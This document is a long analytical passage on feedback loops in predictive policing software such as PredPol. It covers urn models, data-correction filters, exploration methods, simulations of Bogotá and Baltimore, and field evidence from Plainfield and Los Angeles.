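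Real software doesn't do this, because it prints a map with a fixed number of boxes. It also ranks the areas instead of drawing among them, which can make the loop worse. Suppose A has 11 recorded incidents and B has 10, but B has more crime. An urn would send nearly half the patrols to B, and B would eventually overtake A. A ranking with room for one area sends every patrol to A from the first day. No patrol visits B, so if discovered incidents are the only data, the early mistake becomes permanent, as in the usual description of the loop.

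The model also assumes that patrols do not deter crime. Suppose instead that daily patrols cut what an officer can find in an area by 20 percent, and that patrols on half of the days cut it by 10 percent. With base rates of 11 and 10 percent, A's share of patrols then stops rising at about 71 percent, where a visit to either area has a 9.4 percent chance of finding an incident. The share stops short of 100 percent if full-time patrolling reduces discoveries by a larger percentage than the gap between the two areas, which is 9.1 percent here and 23.6 percent for the two busiest Oakland regions. Even modest deterrence would therefore keep one area from receiving all the patrols when crime rates are similar, but it would not necessarily bring A's share close to 52.4 percent.

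Finally, even if A has more crime, a visit to B could turn up more incidents only because dealing is more visible there. The urn would then send all patrols to B in the long run, because it responds to what officers find.

### Whether concentration is a mistake

Ensign and colleagues count 100 percent as an error because they want patrols in proportion to crime. They give little argument for that goal, and others are at least as plausible. If the aim is to detect as many offences as possible and discovery rates never fall, the department should send the officer to the worse area every day. With the Oakland rates, this yields 3.69 incidents a day, compared with 3.31 under the proportional split. Yang and colleagues make the same point about slot machines, where a gambler who knew the expected payoffs would always play the best one.

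May and Flournoy study this urn because one colour's share approaches 100 percent. Their two colours are treatments in a clinical trial, and each success adds balls for the treatment that produced it. Over time, nearly all patients get the better treatment, which May and Flournoy call "desirable from an ethical point of view". By that standard, the policing urn's concentration would be desirable but too slow.

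The comparison has limits, because a second officer on the same block can find only what the first one missed, while a drug that works for the first patient works as well for the thousandth. In a sequel, *Decision making with limited feedback*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) drop the proportional goal and try to minimise the number of undetected crimes. In their model, each officer can catch at most one crime a day, so extra officers in a quiet region are wasted. Suppose three regions have two, one and four crimes, and a department with four officers sends one to the first region and three to the second. It catches two crimes, when it could have caught four, and it misses five and wastes two officers. Nobody can observe the five missed crimes, but the department can see that two officers found nothing. The numbers of missed crimes and wasted officers are equally far above their minimums,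 so the department can learn to reduce undetected crime by reducing wasted patrols.

Elzayn and colleagues propose a fairness goal instead, under which people who commit the same crime in different districts should have about the same chance of arrest. The fair split of patrols depends on how well officers can identify offenders. If they stop people at random, the department should divide its officers in proportion to population, whatever each area's crime rate. If they can identify offenders perfectly but are too few to catch them all, the fair split is roughly proportional to crime, the goal Ensign and colleagues chose. Sending every patrol to one area fails in both cases, because offenders elsewhere would face no risk of arrest by a patrol.

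Concentrating patrols in one area is thus a mistake under some goals and not others, but the urn's estimate of crime is wrong under all of them. When 90 percent of the balls are red, the estimate is that A has nine times as much crime as B, although the true ratio may be 1.1. A department that wanted only to maximise arrests might be content with where its officers went, but its records would badly mislead it if it used them to decide which area needed street lighting, youth programmes or a new police station.

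## Correcting the data for where patrols were sent

The urn model produces a runaway feedback loop because officers discover more incidents wherever they patrol more. Ensign and colleagues propose removing this surplus before retraining. The department randomly decides whether to keep the record of each discovered incident, and is more likely to discard records from areas it patrols more often.

### The filter

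In the urn model, the department makes this correction by drawing a second ball after each discovery. It adds a new ball for the discovery only if the second ball's colour differs from the first's. If A gets a share $x$ of the patrols, a discovery in A adds a ball with probability $1-x$, and a discovery in B adds one with probability $x$.

Suppose A gets 90 percent of patrols and officers in either area find an incident on 10 percent of visits. Out of 1,000 patrols, 900 go to A, where officers find 90 incidents, and 100 go to B, where they find 10. The raw records therefore contain nine times as many incidents from A. The filter keeps 10 percent of A's records and 90 percent of B's, which leaves nine from each.

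On an average day, the filtered urn gains

$$x\,\lambda_A\,(1-x) \;\text{ red balls and }\; (1-x)\,\lambda_B\,x \;\text{ black balls.}$$

The factor $x(1-x)$ appears in both, so the ratio of red to black among the new balls is $\lambda_A/\lambda_B$, whatever the current split of patrols. With discovery rates of 11 and 10 percent, 52.4 percent of the new balls are red, and the urn approaches that share from any mixed starting point.

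Survey statisticians have used the same principle since Horvitz and Thompson published it in 1952. When a survey is more likely to reach some households than others, analysts weight each answer by one over the probability of reaching that household. For the patrols, this means dividing A's 90 incidents by 0.9 and B's 10 by 0.1, which gives 100 for each. The filter does this by discarding records instead of weighting them. It keeps a record from A with probability $1-x$, which is the weight $1/x$ times $x(1-x)$, and a record from B with probability $x$, which is the weight $1/(1-x)$ times the same factor. Weighting wastes less data, but discarding works with software that accepts only a list of incidents. A department could filter its own records without access to the vendor's code.

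### Reported incidents

Reported incidents don't depend on where patrols went, so filtering them would create a new error. If areas A and B each had 100 reports and A got 90 percent of the patrols, the filter would leave 10 from A and 90 from B. The department therefore has to record how it learned of each incident and filter only those that officers discovered.

Ensign and colleagues add a second adjustment. On days when an area has no patrol, they raise the weight of its reports from $w_r$ to 1 to make up for the missing discoveries. This seems unnecessary, because filtered discoveries and accurate reports both already arrive in the ratio $\lambda_A/\lambda_B$, so their sum does too. With both adjustments in place, equal weights, and the rates for Oakland's two busiest regions, the average drift would bring the first region to 55.2 percent instead of the correct 56.7. That 1.5-point error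 would be hard to see in a chart of simulation runs.

### What the correction did in simulations

Ensign and colleagues repeated their Oakland simulations with the corrected urn. Over 1,000 days, the top region's share of patrols appeared to converge to the correct value, which was 56.7 percent when it was paired with the runner-up and 61.0 percent when it was paired with the random region. This happened both with discovered incidents alone and with discovered and reported incidents together.

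Removing 1 percent of the balls each day helped by clearing out old records. Without removal, judging by the average growth of the counts, the top region's share against the randomly chosen one would take about two years at one patrol a day to fall from 98.9 to 90 percent, and nearly seven years to reach 70. But removal also keeps the urn small. For the two busiest regions, the corrected urn would hold only about 160 balls, so its estimate would typically be off by at least four percentage points, however long it ran.

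PredPol's algorithm was less steady. In these simulations it trained on the previous 180 days, and a random draw sent the officer to one of two regions, with each region's chance proportional to its predicted rate. Without the correction, the predictions varied wildly between runs. With filtered inputs, they fluctuated around the correct ratio, but the process was "still quite noisy". Ensign and colleagues attribute the noise to PredPol's own predictions, though the filter probably contributed, since it discards about half of all discoveries even when the split of patrols is correct.

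### Where the filter fails

When crime rates are equal, the filter keeps a share $2x(1-x)$ of discoveries, where $x$ is one area's share of patrols. This is 50 percent at an even split and 18 percent at 90/10. At 99/1 it is only about 2 percent, so the next forecast would use about two of every 100 incidents discovered. Weighting would keep all 100 but would hardly be more reliable, because the single incident from the less-patrolled area would count about 99 times as much as each incident from the other area.

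If patrols never visit an area, there are no discoveries there to reweight. Once the urn loses its last black ball, the officer goes to A every day and the filter discards every discovery, because the second ball can never have the other colour. The software's actual maps cause the same problem. A cell in the top 20 gets a patrol and the next cell doesn't, so their probabilities are 1 and 0, and the second cell's weight would be one over zero, which is undefined. The simulation avoided this by choosing the officer's destination at random, which departments don't do. Officers spend some time outside the selected cells, and a department could calculate weights from vehicle-location records instead of the forecast, but some blocks would still have almost no patrol time.

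The two-colour rule also doesn't extend directly to a whole city. Ensign and colleagues expect their solution to generalise, though they foresee technical difficulties with very small probabilities. With a thousand blocks that each get about 0.1 percent of patrols, a second draw would almost always have a different colour from the first, so the filter would keep 99.9 percent of the records and correct almost nothing. A working version would have to keep each record with a probability inversely proportional to its block's share of patrols. If the least-patrolled block got a hundredth of the average, this would discard about 99 percent of the records.

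The filter also assumes that discoveries rise in proportion to patrols. That holds if officers stop people at random, but if they can identify offenders perfectly, discoveries stop rising once they have caught everyone. Suppose A and B each have four offenders, and the department sends nine officers to A and one to B. If each officer can make one arrest, they catch four people in A and one in B. The filter keeps an average of 0.4 arrests from A and 0.9 from B, so B appears to have more than twice as much crime as A. The algorithm of Elzayn and colleagues would avoid this error because it accounts for the five idle officers in A. They think real policing lies between random stops and perfect identification, perhaps at a different point in each district.

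The correction also fails to remove the bias caused by unequal reporting. In the earlier example, residents of the second Oakland region report only half as much crime as they should. The uncorrected urn gives the first region 75.5 percent of patrols, and filtering the discoveries lowers this only to 69.0 percent, which is still 12 points too high. The filter discards most of the discoveries, which were accurate in this example, so the model relies mainly on the inaccurate reports. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions might not work if recorded rates do not follow true crime rates.

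### Sending patrols in order to learn

PredPol's equation came from seismology, where this problem hardly arises. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats a remark from an article by Haskins that "you have seismographs everywhere", so an earthquake will be detected wherever it happens. Police could get closer to that coverage by deliberately sending some patrols to places the forecast would not send them.

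The simplest way to keep every area patrolled is to reserve a fixed share of patrols for places chosen at random. With two areas and 10 percent of patrols in reserve, each area gets at least 5 percent, even if the software ranks the areas and sends all the remaining patrols to the top one. If each record is weighted by the inverse of its area's share of patrols, no weight then exceeds 20, and an early mistake can't become permanent. The random patrols also produce a small set of records that the forecast did not influence. Proposals to score an AI only when nobody reads its answer use the same idea.

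Random visits produce data on single blocks very slowly. Suppose a city has 1,000 block-sized cells and officers make 50 visits a day, five of them at random. Each cell gets a random visit about every 200 days. If officers find an incident on one visit in ten, they make one discovery per cell about every five and a half years, and PredPol's window covers only one year. If the city were divided into 20 districts instead, the same five visits a day would produce about nine discoveries per district each year, which is enough to notice a neglected district.

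More efficient methods come from the study of bandits, problems in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines while paying to play them. *Decision making with limited feedback*, the sequel by Ensign and colleagues, treats the allocation of $k$ officers to $d$ regions over $T$ days as a problem of this kind. They measure regret, the number of crimes missed beyond those that the best fixed allocation would have missed. Because wasted patrols can stand in for missed crimes, a bandit algorithm can learn from what officers observe, and its total regret grows no faster than a multiple of

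$$k\,d\,\sqrt{k\,T}$$

Since this grows more slowly than $T$, the average regret per day approaches zero, even for the worst possible crime pattern. But no allocation can miss more than $k$ extra crimes a day, so the bound is useful only once it falls below $k$ a day. Ignoring the constant factor, that takes about $d^2k$ days, or 55 years for 50 officers and 20 districts. If residents reported every crime, it would take a little over four years. Real crime is more regular than the worst case, so an algorithm might well learn much faster.

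Elzayn and colleagues' Poisson assumption gives faster results and requires hardly any deliberate exploration. Their algorithm allocates officers according to its current estimates, but if that would leave a district with none, it repeats the previous day's allocation, so every estimate keeps updating. They tested it on simulated days drawn from Philadelphia's crime reports for 2006 to 2016, which average 564 incidents a day across 21 districts. With 500 officers, the allocation reached its target well before the end of the 2,000-day run. The algorithm still underestimated crime in every district, but by such a consistent amount that its estimates had a correlation of 0.9975 with the true rates, which was good enough for dividing up patrols.

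Without that assumption, a district might have little crime on most days and a huge amount on a few, and a small patrol could not tell it apart from a district with moderate crime on those few days. Elzayn and colleagues prove that an algorithm can rule this out only by repeatedly sending each district at least half as many officers as it has residents, which no city could do.

Deterrence makes learning even harder. *Sequential Decision Problems with Weak Feedback* (2022) covers cases, including police patrols, where enough resources prevent the loss that the learner wants to measure. If a patrolled block stays quiet, the department can't tell whether the patrol prevented a crime or there would have been none anyway.

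### The cost to the people patrolled

Sending a patrol to gather data is more serious than trying a bad slot machine, which loses a gambler a coin, because officers can stop and search people. The Marshall Project's *Policing the Future* (2016) follows an officer in Jennings, Missouri, during a trial of HunchLab. Driving through the corner of a box that the software had marked for aggravated assault, he pulled over a car with darkly tinted windows. He smelled marijuana, frisked the driver, a young Black man, and found a pistol under the seat. The forecast was for assault, but the officer made the stop because of the window tint. An exploratory patrol could lead to the same kind of stop on a block where the department had no particular reason to expect crime.

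The law professor Joh (2025) argues that police adoption of new algorithmic surveillance tools amounts to experimenting on human subjects, and calls for controls set in advance. Her argument applies especially to exploration, which is an experiment by design. *Exploring or Exploiting?*, by Bird, Barocas and colleagues, raises similar questions about automated systems that experiment on the people who depend on them. People in a randomly chosen block haven't agreed to take part, and the better forecast may mostly benefit people elsewhere.

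*Decision making with limited feedback* addresses this difficulty in its other case, parole. A parole board learns whether prisoners reoffend only if it releases them, so the algorithm sometimes releases people whom it predicts will reoffend. Ensign and colleagues concede that this may not be tenable. They suggest using the existing variation between judges, since courts often assign cases at random and some judges are more lenient than others. But this works only where judges disagree. If hardly any would release a convicted murderer, the records contain little about whether released murderers reoffend.

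Exploration also takes officers away from other areas. When PredPol rejected a different change to its algorithm, its chief executive told The Markup that the change would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods". This objection also has some force against exploration if patrols prevent crime, but it depends on the current forecast having correctly identified the most vulnerable neighbourhoods, and exploration would test that.

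A department could limit the losses from exploration or divide them more fairly. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) restricts exploration to cases near the decision threshold, where a wrong decision does less harm. For patrols, that could mean trying the cells ranked just below the map's cutoff, though areas whose scores were far too low would remain unexplored. In *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, Baek and Farias (2021) ask how much of the loss each group should bear. They use the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the groups' gains, and find that a fair division need not add much to the total loss. Their case study is about dosing the blood thinner warfarin, a treatment from which patients stand to benefit. Residents would disagree about whether extra patrols are a benefit or a burden, so a police department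 would have to settle that question before deciding how to divide them fairly.

St. Louis County, whose officers patrol Jennings, used a cruder method to spread its patrols. According to The Marshall Project, it asked HunchLab for two boxes in every patrol area, rich or poor. This guarantees some police presence in each area, though not on each block, without random patrols.

### Leaving discovered incidents out

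The county also asked for forecasts only of serious felonies that lead to emergency calls. This makes the filter unnecessary, because the model uses no incidents that patrols discovered. Recommendations on place-based prediction published by the National Academies also call for excluding crimes that police discover. Azavea, which made HunchLab, says in *Why We Sold HunchLab* that the software used public reports and no arrests, and that it tracked patrol time to prevent over-patrolling. Its successor, SoundThinking's ResourceRouter, relies on crimes reported mostly by victims or witnesses. It sets a 15-minute timer for each visit to a box, then blocks the box for a while so that officers have to go elsewhere.

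In *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024), Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues doubt whether the filter applies to such systems at all, because the systems also use weather, holidays and the locations of liquor stores, which don't come from police activity. Two of the five authors work for SoundThinking. These inputs do not need filtering, but the model still learns from recorded crimes how much weight to give each input. If those records include discovered incidents, a department would need to filter them whatever other inputs the model uses.

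For burglary and car theft, leaving out incidents that patrols discovered is probably better than filtering them. It loses little data and requires no experiments on residents, although it doesn't correct for unequal reporting. For drug dealing and other offences that few people report, it would leave the software with almost nothing to learn from. A department that still wanted a forecast would have to accept the noise from filtering or send patrols out to collect data.

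## Later simulations with other cities, crimes and models

A forecast depends on how readily people call the police, even when the data include no incidents discovered by police. Akpinar and colleagues measured this effect in a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia. Their model is trained only on victims' reports, and patrols do not affect the data, so there is no feedback loop.

### Bogotá: unequal reporting without feedback

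Bogotá's chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents on crime and publishes some results by district, which few cities do. Depending on the district, 5 to 18 percent of residents were victims of a crime in the first half of 2014, and 13 to 33 percent of victims told the police. Akpinar and colleagues used these rates to generate six years of artificial crime from an equation like PredPol's. They fitted a model of the same form and marked the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest predictions, about 5.7 percent of the city.

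The model gave every district about the right number of hot spots when it was trained on all crimes, but when it was trained only on reported crimes, the Usaquén district got 20.4 percent of the hot spots it should have had and Kennedy got 126.1 percent. Victims in Usaquén report 13 percent of crimes, which is 43 percent below the average of 22.7 percent across districts. Usaquén lost a much larger share of its hot spots, 80 percent, because a map with only 50 places magnifies differences near the cutoff.

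The errors didn't consistently favour rich or poor areas. Usaquén is one of the wealthiest districts, while Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, also has a below-average reporting rate of 17 percent.

One obvious remedy, dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate, brought the number of hot spots in each district closer to the true number but didn't reliably pick the right squares. Suppose two squares in Usaquén each have ten crimes, and victims report three in one square and none in the other. Dividing by the district's reporting rate of 0.13 turns the three into 23 but leaves the zero unchanged. A full correction would need a reporting rate for every square, and no survey is that detailed. The Bogotá survey also sorts its answers by where victims live, which may not be where the crime happened.

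### Hot spots from random crime

In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing* (2022), Chapman, Grylls and colleagues simulated the opposite case, feedback without unequal data. They scattered crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 cells, so that no cell was more dangerous than another. Police recorded about 30 percent of crimes by default and more where PredPol's algorithm predicted more crime. By day 10, the cells had begun to separate into heavily and lightly recorded groups. When Chapman and colleagues switched off the police recording, the algorithm correctly treated the crimes as random background, and no hot spots formed.

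*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, a 2026 study of Baltimore by Samin Semsar and three colleagues, suggests that limited police resources might explain this. Their simulation sent police only to the ten top-ranked areas, so they argue that hot spots would have appeared even if every area had the same score. But Chapman and colleagues describe no such limit. In their simulation, a cell's recording rate rises gradually with its predicted crime. The increase is zero for cells two or more standard deviations below the average prediction and reaches its maximum at two standard deviations above.

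A fixed number of patrolled cells therefore can't explain the result, but this scaling probably can, because it depends on the relative positions of the cells' predictions and not on the absolute size of the differences. If nearly all predictions lay between 9.9 and 10.1 crimes, the highest cells would still get the full increase in recording and the lowest would get none. Chance fluctuations would then produce large differences in recorded crime, much as they do when software ranks the cells.

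The loop also needs patrols to raise the recording rate by enough. When the default rate was higher and patrols added less to it, the cells didn't separate. Ten simulated days can also include years' worth of crimes. One version of the simulation had 16,000 crimes a day, or ten per cell, so each cell would have 100 crimes in ten days. A block with seven crimes a year would take about 14 years to have that many. With crime numbers closer to those in real police data, the loop was weaker and the results were inconclusive.

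### Changing the patrol rule and the discovery rate

The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Bias in algorithms* (2022) describes simulations that compare ways of allocating police patrols from crime records. In one, two districts have equal crime and no reports from the public, and district 1 starts with 20 percent of patrols and district 2 with 80 percent. When the department divided patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the split stayed at 20-80. When it used naive Bayes, a simple machine-learning classifier, district 2 had every patrol after about 40 weeks. In ten runs that started with an even split, the classifier eventually sent every patrol to district 1 in five runs and to district 2 in the other five, which took between 75 and more than 400 weeks.

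Random variation alone would be far too slow to do this. The simulated city has about 2,400 crimes a year, of which a third, or about 800, enter the records. At that rate, a proportional rule would typically take centuries to drift to one side, even if it used only the past year's records. The classifier must therefore have given the leading district more than its share of the records. FRA blames overfitting, in which a model treats random variation as a real pattern, and recommends regularisation, a mathematical penalty on extreme predictions.

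In another simulation, FRA used PredPol's type of model on a city of 25 cells, with most patrols going to the top five. All cells had the same true crime rate, but five had 50 percent more crime in the historical records. Over the first year, the predictions for those five rose and the others fell. In the second year, they all stayed about the same, apart from random fluctuations. As in Oakland, the error grew to a limit, which it reached after a year because the model has a one-year memory. Even when the historical records matched the true rates, the model came to overestimate crime in the top cells.

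The starting records mattered much more here than in the two-district simulation, where FRA found that the initial split of patrols was the least important factor. The patrol rule probably explains the difference, because ranking can make an early mistake persist.

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) added patrols to the Bogotá set-up. In the simulation, police discovered 80 to 100 percent of incidents in hot spots and 20 to 50 percent elsewhere. The simulation covered 105 combinations of these rates and the size of the area patrols affect around a hot spot. Unfairness, measured by how much districts differ in their number of hot spots relative to the correct number, rose from an average of 0.7 percent to 21.5 percent.

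The discovery rate outside hot spots explained 69 percent of the variation in unfairness, and the rate inside them explained only about 5 percent. The inside rate may matter more than this suggests, because she and colleagues varied it by a factor of only 1.25, while they varied the outside rate by a factor of 2.5. If unfairness depended only on the ratio between the two rates, these ranges alone would make the outside rate look about 15 times as important, which is very close to what they found. The loop thus seems to depend on how many times more crime police discover in hot spots than elsewhere. The researchers didn't check the simulation against real policing, and point out that deploying such a system in every configuration to test it would be ethically questionable.

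### Baltimore: PredPol against ordinary crime maps

Even if PredPol's algorithm amplifies errors, a department that drops it will probably go back to ordinary hot-spot mapping, which could be worse. Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol with hot-spot mapping using Baltimore's crime records. They made the maps with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump at the location of each past crime and adds the bumps together. One map used the past month's records, which is closer to common police practice, and the other used a year's, to match PredPol.

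The simulation runs for 300 days from January 1, 2019. Each day, the model assigns either 40 or 400 officers to neighborhoods. Each officer has a 50 percent chance of detecting each crime in their neighborhood that day, so two officers have a 75 percent chance and four have a 94 percent chance. Residents report either no crimes or 40 percent of them, a figure based on national surveys. Only crimes that officers detect or residents report go into the data for the next day. The records cover either all types of crime or aggravated assault alone. Semsar and colleagues ran each of the eight combinations of officer numbers, reporting rate and crime type 20 times.

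Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also distributed officers most evenly among neighborhoods in six, and had the smallest gap in average share of officers between Black and White neighborhoods in five. The one-month map distributed officers least evenly among neighborhoods in all eight. But PredPol's advantage shrank over time, and on the last day the one-year map was the most accurate in six settings. The table gives the number of settings, out of eight, in which each kind of inequality grew during the simulation.

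| Inequality that grew | PredPol | One-year map | One-month map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between individual neighborhoods | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Between Black and White neighborhoods, in share of officers | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Between Black and White neighborhoods, in officers relative to crime | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Semsar and colleagues give these results as percentages, which makes them look more precise than they are. Each of the eight settings counts for 12.5 percentage points, so "62.5 percent of scenarios" means five settings. If the three models were equally good and the settings independent, a given model would still come first in five or more settings about 9 percent of the time. But the settings overlap heavily, since they all cover the same city and the same 300 days. The 20 runs per setting reduce random noise but add no evidence about other places or years. The evidence for PredPol's lead in accuracy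 and its growing inequality between neighborhoods is thus fairly convincing for Baltimore in 2019, but the evidence for its lead on race is weak.

PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighborhoods when it was trained on aggravated assaults, but towards White neighborhoods in most settings when it was trained on all crimes. In the all-crimes simulations, the neighborhoods it most often over-policed relative to their crime included mostly White areas such as Mount Vernon and Canton, but also Sandtown-Winchester, a Black neighborhood that all three models over-policed.

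Black neighborhoods still received more officers on average in most simulations, though the drift towards White neighborhoods often narrowed that gap at first. Semsar and colleagues warn that in a longer run the gap could close and then reverse. A neighborhood's racial label also describes its residents, who may not be the people police meet there. Downtown, which has mostly White residents, had the highest share of officers in most simulations, but many of the people police stop in a city center live elsewhere.

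The urn model predicts that bias will grow steadily when one area has more crime, but in the Baltimore simulation it sometimes shrank before growing again. Real crime moves around with the seasons and changes in policing. If reports come in from a new area, officers gradually shift towards it, and inequality can fall until officers become concentrated there instead. Semsar and colleagues didn't run the simulation for longer because these shifts in crime would have been hard to separate from feedback.

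They also list several limitations. The simulation treats the police database as a complete count of crime, although its contents depend partly on past patrols. It gives every neighborhood and type of crime the same reporting rate, so it can't reproduce the problem found in Bogotá. Simulated patrols don't deter crime, and simulated officers are no more alert in places flagged by the software, though real officers might be. The first limitation matters most for the findings on race. If police had recorded crime in Black neighborhoods more thoroughly before 2019, the simulation would count the extra records as extra crime and treat additional patrols there as justified.

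### Whether the bias comes from the data or the model

Akpinar and colleagues found similar errors when they replaced PredPol's type of model with a simple moving average of past reports. Semsar and colleagues take this as evidence that the bias comes from the data. Chapman and colleagues argue that the choice of model can create a biased loop even without biased data. In their view, PredPol's equation builds in the near-repeat theory of crime, and the software imposes this pattern even on random crime.

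Chapman and colleagues' own experiment doesn't support that explanation well. As Semsar and colleagues point out, switching off police recording changed the model's input data, not the model itself. To test the model, Chapman and colleagues would have had to keep the recording on and use a different algorithm. They also write that the reinforcement comes from police dispatch informed by PredPol, which attributes it to the connection between forecasts and records.

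The Baltimore simulation comes closer to that test, because three methods started from the same records and drifted at different speeds. PredPol also drifted in different directions when it learned from different types of crime. Semsar and colleagues rightly conclude that both data and model matter, but the way patrols produce new records matters too. FRA's technical annex describes the loop as an artefact of system design that can arise with or without machine learning. The urn produces the loop without any machine learning, though the choice of model affects how fast the loop runs.

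According to *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024), many scholars see the bias as an inevitable result of heavier policing in marginalized communities and of an unequal society, rather than a technical glitch. The Baltimore results show that the drift doesn't always go towards Black neighborhoods, but they can't refute this view because the simulation assumes that police records are accurate.

### What determines the direction and speed

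The direction depends largely on the type of crime, because assaults, burglaries and thefts happen in different places. Visibility can also matter more than the amount of crime, as it does in the urn model and did in FRA's two-district simulation when nobody reported crimes.

When districts report crime at equal rates, the reports slow the feedback loop, as in the urn model, but unequal reporting can send most patrols to the district with less crime. This happened in FRA's simulation when two districts had nearly equal true crime and one reported more than twice as large a share of its crime as the other. Reporting rates in Bogotá differ by that much, since the highest district rate is 2.5 times the lowest.

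All of these simulations keep reporting rates fixed, although patrols could change them. Akpinar and colleagues cite research from Milwaukee, where residents, particularly in Black neighborhoods, were less likely to report crime after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026) simulates Bolivia and makes reporting depend partly on trust in institutions, so police records can rise after a reform even if crime does not. In a heavily patrolled neighborhood, lost trust could reduce reporting and lower the forecast even if crime did not fall.

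The drift is slower when predictions rely more on older records. In Baltimore, inequality between neighborhoods grew in three of the eight settings with the one-year map, six with the one-month map, and all eight with PredPol, which had as much data as the one-year map but gave more weight to recent crimes. The advantage of older records may be partly temporary, however, because records from before the simulation stayed in the one-year map throughout but dropped out of the one-month map after a month.

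The number of officers affects the feedback loop. With only 40, most Baltimore neighborhoods get none, so the model gets no new reports from them. With 400, more neighborhoods get at least one officer, and extra officers in the busiest places add little to detection. Going from one officer to four raises the detection rate from 50 to 94 percent, but going from ten to forty hardly changes it.

These figures depend on the assumption that one officer detects half of a neighborhood's crimes in a day, which seems far too high. If residents report 40 percent of crimes and each crime is recorded only once, the data include 40 percent of crimes in a neighborhood with no officer and 70 percent in a neighborhood with one. If the officer detected only 1 percent, the second figure would be 40.6 percent, and the loop would have very little difference to amplify.

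## What field studies found

Researchers and journalists have studied parts of the feedback loop in real police departments, but none followed a full cycle from one forecast to the next. Their best evidence suggests that patrols raise the recorded count of some offences and lower the count of others.

### Whether officers followed the map

Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, almost never visited the boxes where PredPol's software predicted crime. The software made 23,760 predictions for the city between February and December 2018, each for a type of crime, a box and a shift. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) reports that officers visited 129 of them. Police officials called even these visits coincidences and said that the department had never used the software to direct patrols. But The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting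 Crimes* (2023) describes a testimonial on the company's website in which a former Plainfield sergeant says that he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes.

The lack of visits made Plainfield a good place to test the forecasts, because patrols could hardly have deterred or discovered the predicted crimes. The Markup left out the visited boxes and compared the rest with crime reports. A matching crime followed 0.6 percent of the robbery or aggravated assault predictions and 0.1 percent of the burglary predictions.

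These rates are low partly because the city had only 139 robberies and aggravated assaults in that period, against 5,722 predictions. Even a perfect forecaster making that many predictions would have been right only a few percent of the time. The software anticipated 20 of the 139 crimes, or 14 percent. Plainfield covers about six square miles, and by a rough calculation the same number of boxes placed at random would have caught about 2 percent. The forecasts therefore contained some information, but perhaps not much that was new to the police. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a master's thesis that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions themselves.

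Other departments used the software more, though how much more is unclear. In Los Angeles, officers spent 41 percent more time in predicted areas from 2017 to 2018, according to Law360 Canada's account of the inspector general's audit, while vehicle-related crime fell by only 3 percent. But the department's two systems for logging visits often gave very different figures. Isaac reports that officers in Burbank, California, had to spend 45 minutes in each of three boxes. The officers complained that the software chose obvious places such as shopping centers, and sometimes the area around a police station after a surge in reports there.

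### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

The 2011–2013 trial of PredPol's algorithm in Los Angeles is the only randomized evidence on whether the algorithm's maps changed who got arrested. In each of three police divisions, an analyst and the algorithm each drew up a daily map of 20 boxes, and a random draw decided which map officers received. Brantingham and colleagues compared arrests on days when officers received the algorithm's map with arrests on days when they received the analyst's. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, so they had a stake in the result.

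Across the divisions as a whole, the ethnic makeup of the people arrested did not differ detectably (p = 0.70), and the total number of arrests didn't change significantly. Inside the boxes, however, officers made about twice as many arrests on the algorithm's days.

| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst's map | Arrests in boxes, algorithm's map | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst's map | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm's map |
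|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood (adjusted for unequal numbers of days) | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The algorithm's boxes also had about twice as many reported crimes as the analyst's. Arrests per crime fell significantly in Foothill and stayed about the same in the other two divisions. Brantingham and colleagues conclude that the algorithm simply sent officers to places with more crime.

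The finding on ethnicity is weaker for the boxes than for the divisions, because the boxes produced so few arrests. In Southwest, Black people made up 70 percent of those arrested in the analyst's boxes and 76 percent in the algorithm's. The true share in the algorithm's boxes could be anywhere from 4 percentage points lower than in the analyst's to 17 points higher.

Isaac disputes the finding. He converted the arrests inside the boxes to rates per 100,000 residents and reports a significant difference for Black residents (p = 0.0003) but not for Latino or White residents. Arrests in the boxes rose from 82 to 182 for Black people, from 67 to 112 for Latino people, and from 20 to 32 for White people. But his test appears to treat the rates as numbers of arrests. Foothill has few Black residents, so scaling turns two arrests under one map and nine under the other into much larger figures,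 which makes chance variation look like strong evidence. The same test on the actual numbers of arrests gives a p-value of about 0.52.

Isaac also compared arrests before and after police began using the software. In the parts of Foothill with the most recorded crime, the monthly arrest rate for Black residents rose by nearly half. He didn't compare this change with arrests in divisions without the software, so a citywide change in policing could explain the rise.

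Isaac's criticism of which arrests the trial counted is better supported. The algorithm predicted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, but Brantingham and colleagues counted arrests for every offence. Isaac found in the Foothill arrest records that 41 percent of arrests during the trial were for minor offences such as loitering and drug possession, and fewer than 11 percent were for property crimes.

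The algorithm learned only from reported burglaries and thefts, so if an officer went to a box and arrested someone for drug possession, the arrest did not affect the next forecast. If a department had also fed drug arrests into the software, those arrests would have influenced later forecasts, creating a feedback loop. Brantingham and colleagues say that "pessimism may be warranted" if the inputs change to arrests or discretionary crimes.

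Even with such inputs, the trial could not have revealed a feedback loop, because both kinds of days shared one data history. If Monday's patrols had added records in a box, the algorithm would have used them on Tuesday, whichever map officers had that day, and the analyst could have seen them too. Any growing bias would have affected both maps. To detect it, researchers would have to assign each district to one method for a year or more. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, did compare districts. In summarizing it, Isaac reports only that property crime didn't change significantly.

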